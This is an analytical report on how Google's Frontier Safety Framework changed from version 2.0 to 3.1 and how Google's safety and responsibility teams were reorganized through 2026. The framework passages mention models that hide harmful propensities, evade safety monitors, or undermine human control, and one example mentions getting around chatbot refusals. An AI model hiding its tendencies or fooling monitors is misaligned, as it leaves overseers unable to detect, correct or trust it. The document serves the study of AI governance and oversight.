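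In exchange, Google lowered the classification of a model that might significantly undermine human control from a CCL, the category for severe harm, to a TCL. In version 2.0, Google had planned to show that a model could be deployed safely even if it were trying to undermine control. Now it can also accept the risk if it considers the model very unlikely to have propensities, or behavioral tendencies, that would lead to significant harm. Those propensities are difficult to establish if the model can hide them.

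Google also deleted the upper misalignment threshold. A model would have reached it by becoming so stealthy that monitoring, the framework's main safeguard against misalignment, could no longer rule out a serious loss of control. The log records the merger of the two domains but not this deletion. Google now expects misalignment to become severe at the machine learning research CCLs, so a model that was excellent at evading monitors but mediocre at AI research would reach no CCL for misalignment. The deletion may matter little in practice, because Google had never specified a safeguard for the upper threshold, and a model capable of seizing control might well be a strong researcher too.

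Google changed its rule on internal use at the same time. Internal deployments now need approval if they are high-risk, rather than if they are large. The glossary lists building security infrastructure and automating machine learning research as examples of high-risk use. A team of five that gave a model control over Google's security systems would need approval under the new rule but perhaps not under the old one. A model that thousands of employees use for routine work would have needed approval under the old rule but might not now. Risk is a more relevant criterion than size, though it is harder to verify.

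### Security level 2+

Google raised its recommendation for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs from level 2 to level 2+. Its examples of the added defenses against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups include:

- teams dedicated to insider risk, and background checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
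- red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers
- round-the-clock incident response and active searches for intruders

Google says that level 2+ "may include" these measures, so none of them is required. It also broadened its security goals beyond preventing theft of a model's weights to include preventing unauthorized changes to them. Levels 3 and 4, which Google recommends for the machine learning research CCLs, now also build on 2+, although the log does not mention this.

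The new level partly addresses an objection to version 2.0 that a capable thief could steal a model and publish it for amateurs to use. Oddly, Google still makes its old argument that the people a CBRN-capable model would help most are unlikely to pose as great a threat as "OC3 groups", RAND's category for cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 2+ is designed to stop roughly those groups. Google does not claim that this level would stop states. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much.

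For models at the misuse thresholds, Google judged that its existing background checks and access restrictions are enough for now to address the risk of employees misusing a model without stealing it.

### The five-step process and the glossary

The process in version 3.0 had three steps: identification, analysis, and a combined step for deciding whether to accept a risk and how to reduce it. Google expanded the process to five steps in version 3.1.

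1. Risk identification: Google works out which severe or significant harms its models could cause, and by what route.
2. Inherent risk assessment: it measures how dangerous a model would be without safeguards.
3. Risk mitigation: it adds safeguards and security.
4. Residual risk assessment: it estimates the danger that remains.
5. Risk acceptance determination: it decides whether that danger is acceptable.

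Separating inherent from residual risk lets readers see whether Google considers a model safe in itself or only because of its protections.

Version 3.1 also changes when Google must repeat a full assessment. After further training, Google compares the new model with the last version it fully assessed, using features such as size and results on general benchmarks. Version 3.0 called for another assessment after any material gain in performance, though Google could skip steps where the earlier work was "still appropriate". Version 3.1 calls for one only if Google also believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, Google may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. This avoids repeating expensive tests after every small update, but it means that whether Google runs a test depends partly on what it expects the test to show.

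The glossary counts versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A much-improved version can therefore fall under the rules for updates, which do not always require a full assessment. The glossary also defines frontier models relative to Google's own products, since their general abilities must "near or exceed those of other Google models". The governance section added no comparable detail.

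Google also wrote in version 3.1 that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific mitigations, because it cannot always anticipate which will be appropriate. That is realistic, but it gives up some of the benefit of deciding on the response in advance. In another small change, Google now promises only to review the framework, not to update it at least once a year as it had promised in version 3.0.

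### When other developers' models count

Several clauses let Google take other developers' models into account, so the outcome can change even when the model itself has not changed. Google added two of these clauses in version 3.0 and kept both in 3.1.

The security clause lets Google judge its protection adequate if it matches that of comparable models. Google does not say whose models it would compare against or how it would learn what security they have. Version 3.0 loosened a related clause on adjusting the recommended levels. Version 2.0 gave the example of a model no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, the other models need only be publicly available with weaker security, whether or not they have contributed to harm.

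The clause on releases applies to misuse. When judging the remaining risk, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if a similar model is available with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

Suppose a type of attack succeeds 10 percent of the time without AI and 15 percent of the time with help from a rival's public model, and that Google's new model would give the same help. Google measures its threshold against a world without generative AI, so it counts an increase of 5 percentage points, which may be enough to reach the CCL. But attackers can already get that help from the rival's model, so releasing Google's might barely raise the success rate. Google could therefore find that its model reaches the CCL and still consider its release acceptable.

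This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equivalent. It is less convincing as a rule for the whole industry, because the first company to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards would lower the standard for all the others. The rival might also withdraw its model or fix its safeguards later, leaving Google's model as the easiest to misuse. Google says it may revise a risk assessment after release, but it does not commit to doing so when a competitor's product changes.

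In version 3.1, Google also deleted the words "for example" from its acceptance criteria, so they now read as the actual conditions for accepting a risk rather than as illustrations. The conditions still contain the clauses about other models, which leave Google some flexibility.

### A model that reaches the CBRN threshold

Suppose Google's tests show that a new Gemini model reaches the CBRN CCL under versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 because it gives a small group with modest equipment enough help with a chemical weapon. Each version sets different conditions for what happens next.

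| Question | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan after the alert? | A governance body | Not stated | Not stated |
| How secure must the weights be? | Level 2 recommended, but adjustable | Level 2, or security Google judges adequate | Level 2+, or security Google judges adequate |
| What must Google write before release? | A safety case | A safety case | A residual risk assessment and a safety case |
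| Which releases need approval? | General availability | External releases | External releases |
| Does use inside Google need approval? | No | No | No |

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 require an approved safety case even if Google first wants to give the model to only fifty outside testers. Version 2.0 required one only for general availability. For such a small release, version 3.1 lets Google skip the full capability assessment if its governance function would accept the risk even assuming that the model had reached the threshold.

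All three versions require an approved safety case before a public launch. To make that case, Google would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test whether people can get around the refusals, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. No version sets a maximum rate at which the safeguards may fail. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 explicitly allow Google to count it in favor of release if a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Version 2.0 did not rule out this comparison, but the only examples it gave of what a safety case should consider were the likelihood and consequences of misuse.

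Version 3.1 makes the biggest difference for a model that is slightly below the CCL but could help cause significant, though not severe, harm. Earlier versions of the framework did not require approval for such a model, but it now needs safeguards, a residual risk assessment and internal approval before external release.

### An outside assessment of version 3.1

In the Frontier Risk newsletter, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, called the update "a meaningful improvement". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* mainly credited the TCLs, which start the work of reducing a risk before it becomes severe, and the higher security level. The researcher recommended that other companies consider a similar lower tier and found protection against insiders especially valuable now that more people recognize the threat. The researcher also tentatively welcomed Google's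 decision to keep a single framework, and thought the separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had each published for their legal obligations were unnecessary.

The criticisms mostly concern what outsiders can verify. Google says it may involve external experts "as needed", but does not say when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised outside review of its published Risk Reports under certain conditions. The researcher also wants Google to explain the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm, which is the only thing that distinguishes the two tiers. That difference also determines whether Google must write a safety case, so the worked example above is unclear too.

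The researcher's most important criticism is that Google does not say which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth and situational awareness TCL, which the researcher calls "arguably the most important TCL to get right". The governance section also does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The researcher observes that Google issued press releases for the earlier versions but not for version 3.1, and that the text refers to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind". Google did add a short passage on the TCLs to its September 2025 announcement, but the passage omits the higher security level and the merger of the two domains.

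The researcher does not discuss the deleted misalignment threshold, and that deletion weighs against the favorable verdict. For CBRN risks, version 3.1 is clearly stronger than 3.0, because Google added a tier and raised its security while keeping the existing CCL. For misalignment, Google added a working procedure at the lower threshold but removed the upper threshold.

### Changes across the four versions

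The table shows how each change affects what Google requires of itself. A change is marked "unclear" if it strengthens one part of a provision and weakens another, or if its effect depends on terms Google has not defined.

| Provision | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN thresholds | Unclear: more weapons, but no expert threshold | Unclear: more actors, but harm must be severe | Stronger: TCL added |
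| Cyber thresholds | Slightly stronger: large cost cuts count | Weaker: threshold for attacks on poorly protected targets removed | No change |
| Manipulation threshold | None | Stronger: CCL added | No change |
| Machine learning research thresholds | Stronger: full automation counts at a higher cost | Unclear: actual acceleration required, but automating one team may count | No change |
| Autonomy threshold | Weaker: removed | None | None |
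| Misalignment | Stronger: two thresholds added | Unclear: thresholds only illustrative, but research domain covers misalignment | Unclear: procedure added, upper threshold removed |
| Security against theft | Stronger: levels assigned to thresholds | Weaker: matching similar models can suffice | Stronger: level 2+ for misuse |
| External release | Stronger: safety case before general availability | Stronger: extended to external releases generally | Stronger: approval extended to TCLs |
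| Internal use | Weaker: monitoring provision removed | Stronger: safety case for large-scale use at research CCLs | Unclear: "high-risk" replaces "large-scale" |
| Timing of tests | Weaker: fixed intervals removed | Stronger: tied to first external release | Unclear: second condition for repeating tests |
| Pausing | Weaker: "would" becomes "may" | Weaker: sentence removed | No change |
| Effect of other developers' conduct | Weaker: adoption may depend on it | Unclear: general condition removed, specific comparisons added | No change |
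| Revision of the framework | No change | Stronger: update at least yearly | Weaker: review at least yearly |

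## Mergers and moves of safety teams from 2022 to early 2026

Several of Google's reorganizations before August 2026 moved people who checked products for unfair or unethical results, but no public evidence shows that those people worked on the framework. The clearest exception was the creation in early 2024 of the AI Safety and Alignment organization, which included the group that developed the framework. The April 2023 merger also mattered because it put the people who later wrote the framework in the same laboratory as those building Gemini.

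| Date | Change | Did it involve people who worked on the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team moves to the Office of Compliance and Integrity | No sign of it |
| April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind merge | Yes, several of its later leaders |
| January 2024 (reported) | Google splits up Responsible Innovation | No sign of it |
| Early 2024 | Google DeepMind forms the AI Safety and Alignment organization | Yes, directly |
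| By April 2024 | Some responsibility teams move to Trust and Safety | Unknown |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams move from Google Research to Google DeepMind | Unknown |
| October 2024 | Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Only indirectly |
| 2024 to 2026 | Framework work spreads to many Google teams | Yes, without a single datable move |

### The Responsible Innovation team

Jen Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018, the year the company published its AI Principles, a charter covering issues such as unfair bias, safety and privacy. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team used experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice to check that products had "fair and ethical outcomes".

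Reviews under Google's AI Principles could delay a release. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the example of Parti and Imagen, two text-to-image models. The reviewers worried about deepfakes and harmful stereotypes, so Google at first blocked the models from depicting people, even in internal tests. This disappointed internal users. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces to test whether existing software could identify the photorealistic ones. It could, so Google narrowed the ban to photorealistic faces. Google still did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to generate people with lighter skin.

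This was a real check on a launch, but it dealt with harms the framework does not cover, such as demeaning pictures.

Google announced in the same document that it had "recently" moved Responsible Innovation into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, a company-wide unit within global affairs. It wanted "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a sign of maturity. It had also expanded the team that year. A central office made some sense for a team that reviewed products from across Google, but it makes less sense for a team that tests one laboratory's models.

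In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google reported more than 500 AI reviews that year, over twice as many as the year before. Most were about putting generative AI into products. Google was also merging AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks, and some divisions, including Google Cloud, had their own specialized review processes. Google wrote that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles operations "across different functions" to make its approach more comprehensive.

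Press reports in January 2024 described a breakup of the Responsible Innovation team. Google's wording is consistent with those reports, although it does not name the team. Distributing reviewers can bring them closer to the products they review and help with a growing workload. It can also leave no single group with the standing to object when several products have the same problem. The number of reviews does not show which effect was larger, because it does not measure how often Google changed or stopped a product.

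### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023, Google announced that it would combine DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. DeepMind was a London laboratory best known for systems that played games and predicted protein structures. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that people inside Google generally saw DeepMind as working on ideas with no direct use in products. Google Research had developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots.

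The main stated reason for the merger was speed. Pichai expected the combined group to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", and he and Hassabis also presented the changes as a way to develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023). In a letter to staff, published in the same source, Hassabis argued that building general AI safely meant solving very hard scientific and engineering problems, which required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. His argument supports a well-resourced laboratory but doesn't address how the company would protect safety staff when speed and caution conflicted.

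Hassabis became head of the merged laboratory. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI and research work, became chief scientist. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean would no longer oversee large teams. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, took over Google Research.

The reported objections were mostly to the competitive pressure that also led to the merger, rather than to the merger itself. Alba and Love wrote that some workers felt demoralized by the rush to release generative AI, and that workers had described compromises on misinformation and other harms as Google tried to catch up with ChatGPT. In *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one reader suspected from the tone of Hassabis's letter that the merger had not been Hassabis's choice, but this is an outsider's guess and weak evidence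 of what happened.

The merger probably made a Google-wide framework easier to write, because a research laboratory with few ties to products would have had a harder time setting rules for all of Google's products. Shah and colleagues said the key difference between their framework and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI is the breadth of Google's business. Google uses frontier language models in many places rather than in one chatbot and one service for programmers, which affects who must be consulted on the framework and how Google plans its protections.

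It also moved the Brain researchers out of Google Research, while the division's work on responsible AI stayed there under Manyika. As a result, the people studying the social effects of Google's models were in a different organization from many of the people building them.

### The AI Safety and Alignment organization

The creation of Anca Dragan's organization in early 2024 is the reorganization most closely tied to the framework, because the new organization included the Frontier Safety group. Dragan and Allan Dafoe, two of the four leaders of the AGI Safety and Alignment team, also signed Google's announcement of version 1.0.

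At least part of the organization came from regrouping existing staff. Shah and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that their team had "evolved into" the AGI Safety and Alignment team since its previous public update, and had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months (1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.9).

In a comment on the post, a member of the team estimated that 30 to 50 people worked on AGI alignment and frontier safety, depending on how the boundaries were drawn. If the figure was 40, the team would have had about 21 people at the start of 2023. This calculation is rough because the growth rates are based on one way of drawing those boundaries, though the team member expected other ways to give similar results.

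The estimate left out people working on the safety of current products and on defenses against attacks on models. Much of that work belonged to Gemini Safety, the team in Dragan's organization that handled safety training and ran automated attacks on the models. The team member wrote that there was no sharp line between the two teams' work. The organization therefore combined research on extreme risks with everyday product safety, and its formation affected more than the framework's staff.

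Shah and colleagues did not mention any objections to the new structure or explain why Google had created it. They were describing their own organization, partly to help outsiders build on its research, so their post is a much better source on what the teams did than on any disagreement over the change.

### The moves of April 2024

On 18 April 2024, Pichai told all employees that Google would move all of its work on building large models into Google DeepMind, which would concentrate the most computing-intensive development in one place. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would also move there.

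This move partly closed the gap that the 2023 merger had opened. Pichai wrote that the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level" and strengthen the exchange of information between models, products and users. UKTN (2024) likewise described the aim as a more unified department that could efficiently bring safety research into development. But Pichai presented the changes as a whole as a way to improve "velocity and execution", so Google expected the new structure to speed up development as well as oversight.

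Pichai did not name the teams or say how many people were moving. Google Research had combined its AI ethics work into one organization under Marian Croak a few months before she announced, in May 2021, that Google would double its research staff in the field. Her researchers are the most likely to have moved, but no public document lists who did, so outsiders cannot compare the names with the framework's credits. Most of what Google called responsible AI research in those years concerned fairness, effects on society and the explanation of results, though some of it overlapped with the framework's subjects, such as manipulation and attacks on models.

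Given the reports in January, some of the responsibility teams that Google had already moved into Trust and Safety may have come from Responsible Innovation. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), published the following month, offers circumstantial support for this. Google presented the document as building on five years of annual AI Principles reports, and Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety, provided the foreword. But a shared report does not prove that the same staff had moved.

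In that document, Google described a new team that attacked its generative AI products to find unexpected content-safety problems. The team expanded on the work of an existing red team that looked for security and privacy weaknesses. The new team focused on product safety rather than the severe harms covered by the framework.

The timing suggests that Google had product failures in mind. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* placed the memo in the context of Google's decision earlier that year to pause Gemini's image generator, which had produced historically inaccurate pictures that sometimes replaced white people with people of other races. Pichai had called the images "completely unacceptable". Google's reviewers had been cautious about pictures of people in 2022, but by 2023 they had agreed to allow photorealistic ones with strict testing and filters,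 partly because small businesses could use them.

Pichai wrote in the memo that Google must be "best in class" at deploying "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" products. He did not mention the image generator, but that goal fits the controversy better than it fits a concern about biological weapons or loss of control. Fox Business reported no objections to the transfer of the safety teams.

### The Gemini app team

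On 17 October 2024, Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, its consumer chatbot, from the Knowledge and Information division to Google DeepMind. Sissie Hsiao continued to lead the team, now under Hassabis. Pichai (2024) wrote in *The AI opportunity* that the move would improve feedback between the teams, speed up deployment of new models in the app, and make post-training (adapting a model after its main training run) more efficient.

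The transfer changed the setting in which the people who wrote the framework worked, although nobody named in this announcement was moving into a safety role. Hassabis now oversaw the laboratory that built Gemini, the staff who tested it for severe risks, and the team that offered it to consumers. That could help safety staff take a problem found in the app directly to the people able to retrain the model. It could also give their boss more to lose from a delay, because he now had a product to keep competitive.

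Post-training matters for safety as well as product quality. In research that Shah and Farquhar later summarized, their team concluded that supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers, drives Gemini's safety properties. Bringing app developers closer to post-training staff therefore affected the stage at which Gemini acquires much of its safe behavior. Whether the effect was good depends on how Google resolved conflicts between helpfulness, release dates and safety, which Pichai did not address in his announcement.

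### How framework work spread across Google

When Google published version 1.0 of the framework, the AGI Safety and Alignment team did much of the relevant work. The work later spread across Google, and this seems to have happened gradually as the framework required more kinds of work. Shah and Farquhar did not attribute the spread to a particular reorganization.

One example is probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect signs of misuse. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, helped develop the probes for Gemini. Deploying them required changes to many parts of the software that runs the model. Shah and Farquhar credited the framework with prompting Google to start this sort of work well before it needed the protection.

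The team's priorities also moved closer to products. In 2024, a team member answering questions below the post argued that the group should not make practical safety work its main activity, and guessed that doing so would slow its research about tenfold. By July 2026, the team was focusing more on "landing things in production", according to Shah and Farquhar. Its Deep Alignment group worked with Gemini teams on current models. The team had previously avoided such work because it thought current models were poor stand-ins for future ones.

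The team changed its strategy because it now thought current models were probably similar enough to the systems that would accelerate AI research for its methods to carry over. It also wanted to be prepared if Gemini models themselves soon began to drive that research. The daily work of framework staff can therefore change considerably for technical reasons, without any change to their place in the company.

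By early 2026, Google had described an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council's role is advisory, but its recommendations on the long-term effects of AGI, including technical safety and security, could influence what Google's leaders regard as an acceptable risk.

### Headcounts, budgets and reporting lines

Google announced its largest moves publicly but gave few figures. Even its specific promise to double the number of AI ethics researchers was hard to check. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) reported that Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI team, thought the promise was more "marketing-oriented than actual reality" and said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that Google was still growing its responsible AI teams and increasing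 its overall investment, but gave no number. Hanna had left for an institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of Google, and may have judged the company harshly, but Google could have answered her with a headcount.

The AGI Safety and Alignment team had perhaps 30 to 50 members in August 2024, and King's AI responsibility team had about 90 two years later. Because the available figures cover different teams at different times, they don't show how many people Google gained or lost for safety work in a reorganization. A company can move 50 people into a laboratory and then assign half of them to other projects, or leave a team in place but stop replacing people who quit.

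Budgets are even less visible. Pichai wrote in April 2024 that Google was investing more in AI testing, but he did not say how much or how this compared with spending on development. A salary budget alone would not cover the full cost of testing frontier models, because testers also need computing time.

Google disclosed few reporting lines during the reorganizations. Dean would report to Pichai after the 2023 merger, and the Gemini app team came under Hassabis in 2024, but Google did not publish the positions of the managers below them or say who set the testers' pay and priorities. Most of the moves drew no reported objections, but this does not mean that employees supported them. Alba and Love's sources on Dean's new role asked to remain anonymous because Google had not authorized them to discuss internal matters.

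These gaps also make it hard to trace staff from one move to the next. The 2026 transfer of King's team to global affairs reversed the direction of the April 2024 move, but it is unclear how many of the people who came from Google Research in 2024, if any, were on that team.

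## The reorganization of August and September 2026

On 5 August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over leadership of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. In early September, Google moved Helen King's AI responsibility team, which included many of the laboratory's risk testers, out of the laboratory and into global affairs. The transfer drew less attention than the leadership change but affected the framework more directly, because King's team tests Google's models for CBRN risks.

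| Person or group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind | Head of Google DeepMind, with the title of senior vice president |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google | Co-founder of a new research company |
| AI responsibility team | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
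| Safety teams for model behavior, privacy and security | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, according to an unsigned summary |

### A new head for the laboratory

In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a division of labor. Hassabis would focus on the future of AGI and on science, and would keep leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind for 13 years, would oversee the development of Gemini models, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer products. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the safety or responsibility teams in his message.

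Hassabis described the handover as his own decision, and Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, noted two competing readings of why Hassabis had stepped back. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that employees in London wondered whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One of them called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend.

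A Google spokesperson disputed this and told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers were few and anonymous, but some public facts support their account. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and did not inherit the title of chief executive. On the other hand, Hassabis and much of the leadership remained in London.

The best-documented reason for the change is competition. In May, Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it in June, but the model was still in testing in early August. Google also lost two prominent researchers to competitors in one week in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Dean's departure became public within minutes of the news about Hassabis. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind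 CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean was leaving with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research.

The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that researchers were also still working on separate continents after the 2023 merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides. Google put the leaders of Gemini in one place to fix that. None of these reasons for the reorganization concerns safety, so any effect on safety work was probably a side effect.

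The handover may have changed job titles more than daily work. According to the Bloomberg story, Kavukcuoglu had gradually taken over oversight of Gemini, and one of Nolan's engineers said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Hassabis wrote that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". If so, the people testing Gemini for severe risks were already dealing with a development program that Kavukcuoglu ran.

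The reorganization did change who oversaw that program. As chief executive, Hassabis could presumably have overruled Kavukcuoglu if they disagreed about whether a model was safe to release. As chair, Hassabis advises Kavukcuoglu, and Google has not said whether he can still stop a release. The next person above Kavukcuoglu is now Pichai, who wrote in the same announcement that Google had "to continue to move fast".

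In a statement published in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", but described his main focus as a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap and called for "absolute intention and velocity". Any new head of a laboratory with a late flagship model might say this, and it is not evidence that he would override a safety finding. But it shows that he expected to be judged on delivery, which matters for whether risk testers were better off working under him.

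### The transfer of the AI responsibility team

About three weeks later, Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the AI responsibility team to global affairs. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' 27 August summary, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech says the Journal had also seen discussions on internal message boards, and describes the transfer as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google.

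Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, oversees the company's relations with governments, according to its profile *Kent Walker*. In January 2024, WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that Walker's division also contained Trust and Safety, which had just taken in most of the Responsible Innovation team. If Trust and Safety was still there in 2026, King's team joined a division that already had people testing AI products.

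Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that other safety teams, which work on model behavior, privacy and security, would stay in DeepMind. The article is an unsigned summary, so it is weak evidence. It does not name the teams, but its description fits Anca Dragan's AI Safety and Alignment organization and DeepMind's security and privacy staff.

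If the description is right, the transfer split work that the framework treats as a single process. Suppose a new Gemini model might help someone make a chemical weapon. King's team would measure how much help the model gives, and Dragan's organization would train it to refuse. Google would need both results for its safety case. Before September, one executive ran both groups. Now a dispute between them over whether the refusals are good enough might have to go to Pichai, the lowest-ranking executive known to oversee both divisions.

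That could help if it brings serious disagreements to the top of the company. But it could also discourage people from raising smaller ones, since few employees want to take a dispute over a test result to the chief executive of Google.

### What the staff feared and how Google replied

Members of the team told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they feared that without access to that work they might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES also reports a concern that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

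These fears are plausible because testers need to know what has changed in a model to decide what to test. Suppose developers give a model a new tool for searching chemistry databases two weeks before launch. A tester in the same laboratory might hear about it at a meeting and rerun the chemical weapons tests, but a tester in another division would depend on someone remembering to tell them. Under version 3.1, Google will also repeat a full assessment only after someone notices a gain in the model's abilities.

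Google refused to let alarmed employees transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, which kept the testing team's expertise together. Losing its most experienced members in the week it moved would have left the team badly weakened. However, the refusals also meant that employees who objected to the new arrangement had to accept it or leave the team some other way. Daily News reports that the move had already raised fears of departures.

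Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The reply did not address the staff's concern about distance from Gemini's developers. In 2024, Pichai had moved responsible AI researchers into the laboratory to bring them closer to the developers.

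Both reasons can be sound, because testers benefit from knowing the developers and from working with people who test other products. For example, if Trust and Safety staff have found a new way to get around a chatbot's refusals, King's team could use it in its own tests. Google did not explain in its statement why working with other testers had become more important than knowing the developers.

Daily News also reports that the team would keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources. This is useful because testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, but it does not guarantee access to the right versions of the models. The team needs the models preferably early and without safeguards, so that it can measure what a model could do if someone removed its protections.

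The staff knew the work, so their objections deserve weight, but they also had other reasons to prefer the laboratory. Google DeepMind has prestige among researchers, and a job in a policy division may look worse on a résumé. The accounts do not give the number of people who objected, out of the 90, so it is unclear whether the objections were widespread.

Relations between staff and management were already poor. In April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees later signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and a group in London started a union campaign in May. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the laboratory's AI safety team, resigned in June over the Pentagon deal. According to Nolan, Turner wrote that months of internal advocacy had achieved nothing. These disputes about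 military use fall outside the framework, but they help explain why staff might have distrusted Google's assurances about the transfer.

### Distance from developers and closeness to lobbyists

There is a good argument for moving risk testers out of a laboratory that builds models. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for releasing Gemini on time, and testers whose pay and promotion depended on him would have a reason to avoid delaying a launch. King's team now reports to Walker instead. Many companies similarly have internal auditors report to a committee of the board rather than to the managers they audit.

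Global affairs also has its own reasons to want bad news early. It must answer to governments if the next Gemini model causes harm, and it is not responsible for delivering that model. A policy executive who expects questions from regulators may be more willing to postpone a launch than an executive who is months behind a rival.

However, the comparison with auditors is imperfect, because an audit committee is supposed to have no stake in how the accounts look, while global affairs is responsible for Google's reputation with governments. After the transfer, the same division managed both the people who look for dangers in Google's models and those who tell governments about the models. Its managers could encourage thorough tests and still prefer that the results sound reassuring. They might also want to limit what testers put in writing, since regulators and courts can ask to see it.

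This conflict is probably sharper for the team's research on chatbots than for its weapons tests. The framework requires Google to assess its frontier models for CBRN risks, whichever division the testers belong to. It has no comparable requirement for studies of how chatbots affect people psychologically, so managers have more freedom to narrow or drop them. Those studies also relate to current lawsuits. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (2026) describes one in which parents in North Carolina allege that Google's AI helped their daughter, a seventh grader, plan her suicide. A division that handles legal matters has reason to be careful about research on that subject, but it also has reason to want the research done, because the findings could prevent similar cases.

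The staff said the move would reduce their independence, even though it put more distance between them and the developers. This suggests that they saw policy managers as a greater threat to their independence than Kavukcuoglu. Their preference for the laboratory could also have influenced that view, but they were better placed than outsiders to know how much pressure the developers had put on them.

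A few facts about how the team works would help to show which effect is stronger.

| What to find out | Evidence of useful distance | Evidence of weaker testing |
|---|---|---|
| When does the team get a new model? | As early as before the move | Later, or only in a finished version |
| Who sees its results first? | The people who approve releases | Policy or legal managers, who can edit them |
| What happens after a worrying result? | Google delays or changes the launch | Google launches without answering the objection |
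| What happens when staff leave? | Google hires other testers | The team shrinks or takes on policy work |
| What does the team publish? | Studies that include unfavorable results | Fewer studies, or only favorable ones |

The most informative of these is who sees the results first. Late access would show that the team had lost touch with developers, but that could happen after a move to any other division. If policy managers rewrote test results before the people approving a release saw them, that would directly confirm the worry about lobbying. Evidence that results go straight to those people and sometimes stop a launch would strongly support Google's side.

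Before the move, King was co-chair of Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) described expert reviews that check AI launches against the company's responsibility standards. If King kept that position and members of the team still take part in launch reviews, the transfer may have changed their managers without reducing their influence. If King and the team lost those roles, they would have less say over releases even with full access to the models.

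Outsiders can check only some of this. They can count the team's publications, look at authors' affiliations, and see whether Google publishes its safety reports on time. They would also need to compare the results with the period before September, since a team that had always received models late would not have lost timely access by moving.

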